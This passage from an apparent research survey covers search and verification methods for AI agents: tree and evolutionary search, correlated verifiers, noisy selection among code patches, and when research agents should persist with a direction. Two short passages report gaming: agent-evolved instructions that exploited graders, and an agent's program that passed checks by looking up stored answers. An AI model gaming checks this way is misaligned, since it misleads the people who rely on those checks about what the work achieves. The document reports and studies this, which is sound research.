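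An operator can also ask the agent for different approaches, which takes little effort but has the weakest supporting evidence. Asking Srinivasan and Paragiri's agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields didn't improve its results. In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) told some agents that known approaches would fail, but the study had no comparison group.

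Evolutionary search keeps a collection of candidates, has a model modify the best ones, scores the new versions and repeats. Zhu and colleagues cite Google's AlphaEvolve (2025), which found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across a fleet of machines. Such a system can try thousands of variants, but its progress depends on a scoring method that can distinguish real improvements from variants that scored well by chance.

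Tree search explores a branching set of partial solutions and can return to a branch it passed over earlier. It suits problems where the agent can judge a solution before finishing it.

### LLM-First Search

Most tree searches use a fixed rule to decide when to leave one branch for another. Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, let the model decide. Their method works as follows:

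1. The model scores every move available from the starting position.
2. The software makes the highest-scoring move and puts the others in a queue, ordered by score.
3. At the new position, the software asks the model whether to continue on this path or explore another.
4. If the model continues, it scores the available moves. The software makes the best one and adds the rest to the queue.
5. If the model explores, the software takes the highest-scoring option from the queue and continues from there.
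6. The search repeats steps 3 to 5 until it solves the problem or runs out of tokens.

One test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22. The model might score 5 × 7 = 35 highest and put 3 × 5 = 15 in the queue. It can't reach 22 from 35 and 3, so it chooses to explore, takes 15 from the queue and finds 15 + 7 = 22.

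Herr and colleagues compared the method with three fixed ones. Breadth-first search keeps the five best positions at each level and discards the rest. Best-first search always goes to the position with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, much like the UCB rule in the delegation experiment, and a constant sets the size of that bonus. These are the shares of puzzles solved:

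| Method | Countdown with 7 numbers, GPT-4o | Countdown with 7 numbers, o3-mini | 4×4 Sudoku, GPT-4o | 6×6 Sudoku, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 0% | not tested | 53.7% | not tested |
| Best-first | 11.1% | 13.3% | 41.1% | 0% |
| MCTS, constant 0.5 | 32.6% | 41.1% | 100% | 4.2% |
| LLM-First Search | 47.4% | 78.9% | 96.8% | 25.3% |

The advantage was largest on hard puzzles. With five numbers instead of seven, o3-mini solved 70.5% with LLM-First Search and 69.5% with MCTS.

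The fixed methods can also be sensitive to their settings. When the MCTS constant rose from 0.5 to 1.0, GPT-4o's success on 4×4 Sudoku fell from 100% to 2.2%, while its success on Countdown barely changed. An operator with a new kind of task wouldn't know which constant to use.

Best-first search is the closest comparison because it also keeps a scored queue but never checks whether to stay on the current path. The gap suggests that this check helps, although best-first search also scores positions instead of moves. GPT-4o and o3-mini are now old. Unlike most agent tasks, the puzzles also have solutions that are clearly correct and equally good. The results therefore support tree search for finding a passing candidate, but they don't test the comparison step.

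### What a second check adds

Once there are several candidates, the agent has to reject the wrong ones. In the earlier example, half of the candidates are correct (p), the check passes 95% of correct ones (a) and 20% of wrong ones (b), and a candidate that passes is correct with a probability of 83%. If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the probability for a candidate that passes both is

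pa² / (pa² + (1 − p)b²) = 0.451 / (0.451 + 0.020) ≈ 96%

Two checks of the same kind are rarely independent, because a candidate that fools one is more likely to fool the other. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by letting the false-pass rate vary from one wrong candidate to the next. If r is the correlation between two verdicts on a wrong candidate, the share of wrong candidates that pass both checks is

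b² + r b(1 − b)

With r = 0.3, that share is 8.8% instead of 4%. If verdicts on correct candidates have the same correlation, a candidate that passes both checks has a 91% chance of being correct. With r = 1, the second check only repeats the first, and the probability stays at 83%.

The second check catches a smaller share of errors because it is applied only to those the first one missed. In this example, it passes 20% of all wrong candidates but 44% of the wrong candidates that passed the first check. If 5% of wrong candidates can pass every check of a given kind, adding more checks of that kind cannot raise the probability in this example above about 95%. More checks also reject more correct candidates. Ten independent checks with a = 0.95 would together pass only 60% of them.

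A real second check produced a gain of about this size. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests. Of these, 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later review of the labels. At medium effort, the reviewer accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches (47%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If 83.3% of incoming patches are correct, as they estimate for this kind of task, 90.9% of accepted patches would be correct. High effort raised this only to 91.2%.

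The reviewer may tend to miss the same errors as the tests, or it may just miss many errors of any kind, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. Some of the reviewer's apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks.

Han concludes that changing the model or the source of evidence is more useful than adding similar checks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some support. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer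 rather than a different one. Reviews by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were no better than same-model reviews.

### Why the highest score can mislead

A measured score is a candidate's true quality plus some error. When an agent picks the highest of many scores, it favours candidates whose error is positive. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true score of 50, and measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The highest measured score will average about 59.

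If true quality also varies along a bell curve, with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, then on average the real part of a candidate's lead over the group is

measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 2 and e = 5, only 14% of the lead is real. The top scorer of 20 would appear about 10 points above average but really be about 1.4 points above. Measuring each candidate 25 times and averaging the results would reduce the error to 1 point, so 80% of the lead would be real.

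In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in evolutionary search. The systems they studied evolve the written instructions, tools or other software around an agent rather than solutions to a single task. In one experiment, they generated 100 sets of instructions and ran each set 16 times on each of ten test tasks. Picking the best set for each task appeared to raise the success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. About 9 of those 12.6 points would have appeared even if all 100 sets had been equally good, so the real improvement was a little over 3 points.

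Better candidates therefore existed, but ordinary methods couldn't identify them. In a separate test on pairs of candidates, two methods did no better than chance at picking the better one. Choosing the candidate that did better in a single run was right 49.7% of the time, and having a judge model compare the pair directly was right 49.0% of the time.

Noisy selection can still detect large differences, but those differences often come from faults in the scoring. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported for evolutionary methods on 12 benchmarks. A single added sentence, usually one that exploited the grader, typically recovered 90% of the gain. After they repaired the graders that allowed this, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

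This matters much less when the measurement is precise. Timing error won't make a 92-millisecond program look faster than an 11-millisecond one. When scores are noisy, an agent can measure the leading candidates again on fresh data and choose by the new results, which don't include the luck that put those candidates in the lead.

### Choosing among several patches

In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model choose among the eight patches without seeing the hidden tests. The model first rejected patches that looked wrong, then compared the rest in pairs, with a majority vote on each pair. The chosen patches fixed 76.4% of the bugs, compared with 67.0% for a single run and 79.0% for perfect selection. Of the bugs left unfixed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight.

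Taking the majority vote of repeated comparisons can make the choice between patches more reliable. If a single comparison picks the better patch 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent comparisons picks it 73% of the time. Votes from the same model are usually not independent, though, and repetition doesn't help if each comparison is no better than chance.

The results depend on whether the judge has access to the program's code. With patches from Qwen3.6-27B, the same kind of selection fixed 67.0% of bugs without access and 69.6% with it. Perfect selection would have fixed 79.2%.

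Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, chose by running tests instead of asking a model. Eight runs of Qwen3.5-27B each wrote a patch and some tests for each of the 500 bugs. The number of bugs fixed depended on how the system chose among the patches:

| Method of choosing | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No choice, one run only | 334 to 343 |
| Each run's own tests | 346 |
| First candidate in order of size | 362 |
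| Every run's tests applied to every patch | 376 |
| Perfect choice | 408 |

A run's own tests were almost useless, probably because they had the same mistakes as the patch. Another run's tests are more likely to expose those mistakes. Sharing tests between runs took little extra work because the runs had already written them.

According to *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (2026), useful evidence must be independent of the candidate, or the check will merely confirm the candidate. The evidence must also differ between the candidates, since a test that both pass can't help choose between them.

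Written criteria can meet these conditions too. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), choosing among 16 patches by such criteria fixed 40.6% of bugs with Qwen3-32B and 54.2% with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, compared with 33.6% and 49.0% when choosing by generated tests.

Voting for the most common patch has a different weakness, which *EGSS* (2026) calls consensus error. Several runs may produce the same plausible but wrong fix and outvote the correct one. Judge models can also be inconsistent. In *WitnessGym* (2026), two judges each assessed 1,400 patches three times, and two verdicts from the same judge on the same patch agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. In side-by-side comparisons, the judges also tended to choose the patch on the left, so a harness should at least repeat each comparison with the order reversed.

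Comparing candidates poorly can do more harm than accepting the first one. On the science questions in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, one model-based selector chose the right answer in 5 of the 18 cases where the first answer was wrong but another was right. It also replaced 15 of the 283 correct first answers with wrong ones. When most first candidates are correct and the alternatives are similar, an agent should keep the first unless there is strong evidence for another.

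### Demanding endpoints in chip design

In many research problems, the agent's first few answers all fall short, so it has no adequate candidates to choose from. Zhu and colleagues ran eight trials in which agents developed algorithms for chip-design software. One faculty member and seven students supervised the trials, and several of the topics were outside their expertise.

The researchers set a demanding goal for each trial and left the method open. An independent evaluator, either a scoring program or a separate attempt to refute a proof, judged each result. The researchers sent back answers that solved an easier problem or repackaged a familiar method. Several agents had to work for at least eight hours and reach the goal before they could stop. The researchers told agents that the goal was achievable, and some instructions also included the sentence "Previously explored approaches cannot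 reach the final goal."

In one trial, agents had to connect points on a grid while keeping both the total length and the distance from a central point short. A counterexample disproved the first guarantee they proposed. Within another 53 minutes, 4.8 hours after starting, they had a construction that keeps both quantities within twice their theoretical minimum.

Other trials were less successful. Agents deciding where to place components missed their target of a 5% improvement on both sets of test designs. In another trial, a program passed hundreds of checks by looking up stored solutions instead of computing them. The researchers discovered this when they gave the program inputs that weren't in its archive.

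No comparison isolates the effect of the instructions. Every trial also combined a hard goal, an evaluator, long runs and human redirection, and the prompts varied. A proper test would give agents the same problem, time and evaluator, tell only half of them that known approaches fail, and compare the two groups' ideas and results.

The instruction could also backfire. The best method for the duplicate finder is a standard one, a hash table, and an agent that believed known approaches would fail might never try it. The instruction makes sense only when earlier work has tested the obvious methods and found them inadequate. Setting a demanding goal and rejecting weak answers is less risky, because the agent can still use any method that works.

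### Staying with one direction for 60 steps

Du and Chung (2026) try almost the opposite remedy in their Station project. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, they worry that research agents abandon hard questions for easier ones. Six agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, work in a shared environment for 300 steps, and each agent takes one turn per step.

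One agent becomes the supervisor and stops doing experiments. Each of the others proposes a research direction and commits to it for at least 60 steps. If an agent asks to change direction sooner because of bugs or negative results, the supervisor refuses unless continuing is impossible. GPT-5.5 also reviews each agent's work every 50 steps, in the role of an outside expert.

Du and Chung tested Station on the questions behind three published papers but withheld the findings. Station rediscovered 62.7% of them on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system, rediscovered 15.4%, and three versions of AI Scientist-v2, an open-source research system, rediscovered 14.4% to 20.6%. These systems differ from Station in many ways, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of the commitment rule.

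A closer test removed both the supervisor and the periodic reviews. In three runs on one of the three questions, agents rediscovered 57.9% of the findings, down from 75.8%. The average project length fell from 67.0 steps to 55.5, and agents built less on their earlier discoveries.

This result is promising, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 60-step rule. Some of the reviews encourage persistence, while others encourage exploration by suggesting new ideas and prompting the agent to check whether it is stuck on one method. Removing the reviews therefore removed both kinds of encouragement.

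Committing to a poor direction also doesn't make it worthwhile. One of a withheld paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings and scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

### When to persist and when to switch

Persistence should help when it takes a long time to tell whether an approach works. An early failure is then weak evidence, and an agent that reacts to it will keep abandoning ideas before they can work. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent rejected six approaches on its first day after only small tests, and it might have benefited from a rule to persist. Persistence also makes more sense when later steps build on earlier ones, since switching wastes that work.

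Trying several methods should help when a quick test is informative and one method can be much better than another. For example, a few minutes are enough to show that a hash table beats pairwise comparison, so an agent that spent 60 steps tuning the slower program would waste them. An agent should also switch methods when it has a good reason to think its current one is near its limit. A series of small gains or failed attempts is weaker evidence of this, since many runs that stalled this way later improved.

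An agent's budget limits how many directions it can test fairly. If a fair test takes 60 steps, an agent with 300 steps can test at most five directions, so choosing those five carefully matters more than generating fifty.

Several agents can combine the two approaches by each persisting in a different direction. Station does this to some extent, because the agents choose their own directions and the supervisor may not assign them. This works only if the directions really differ, and someone still has to choose among the results.
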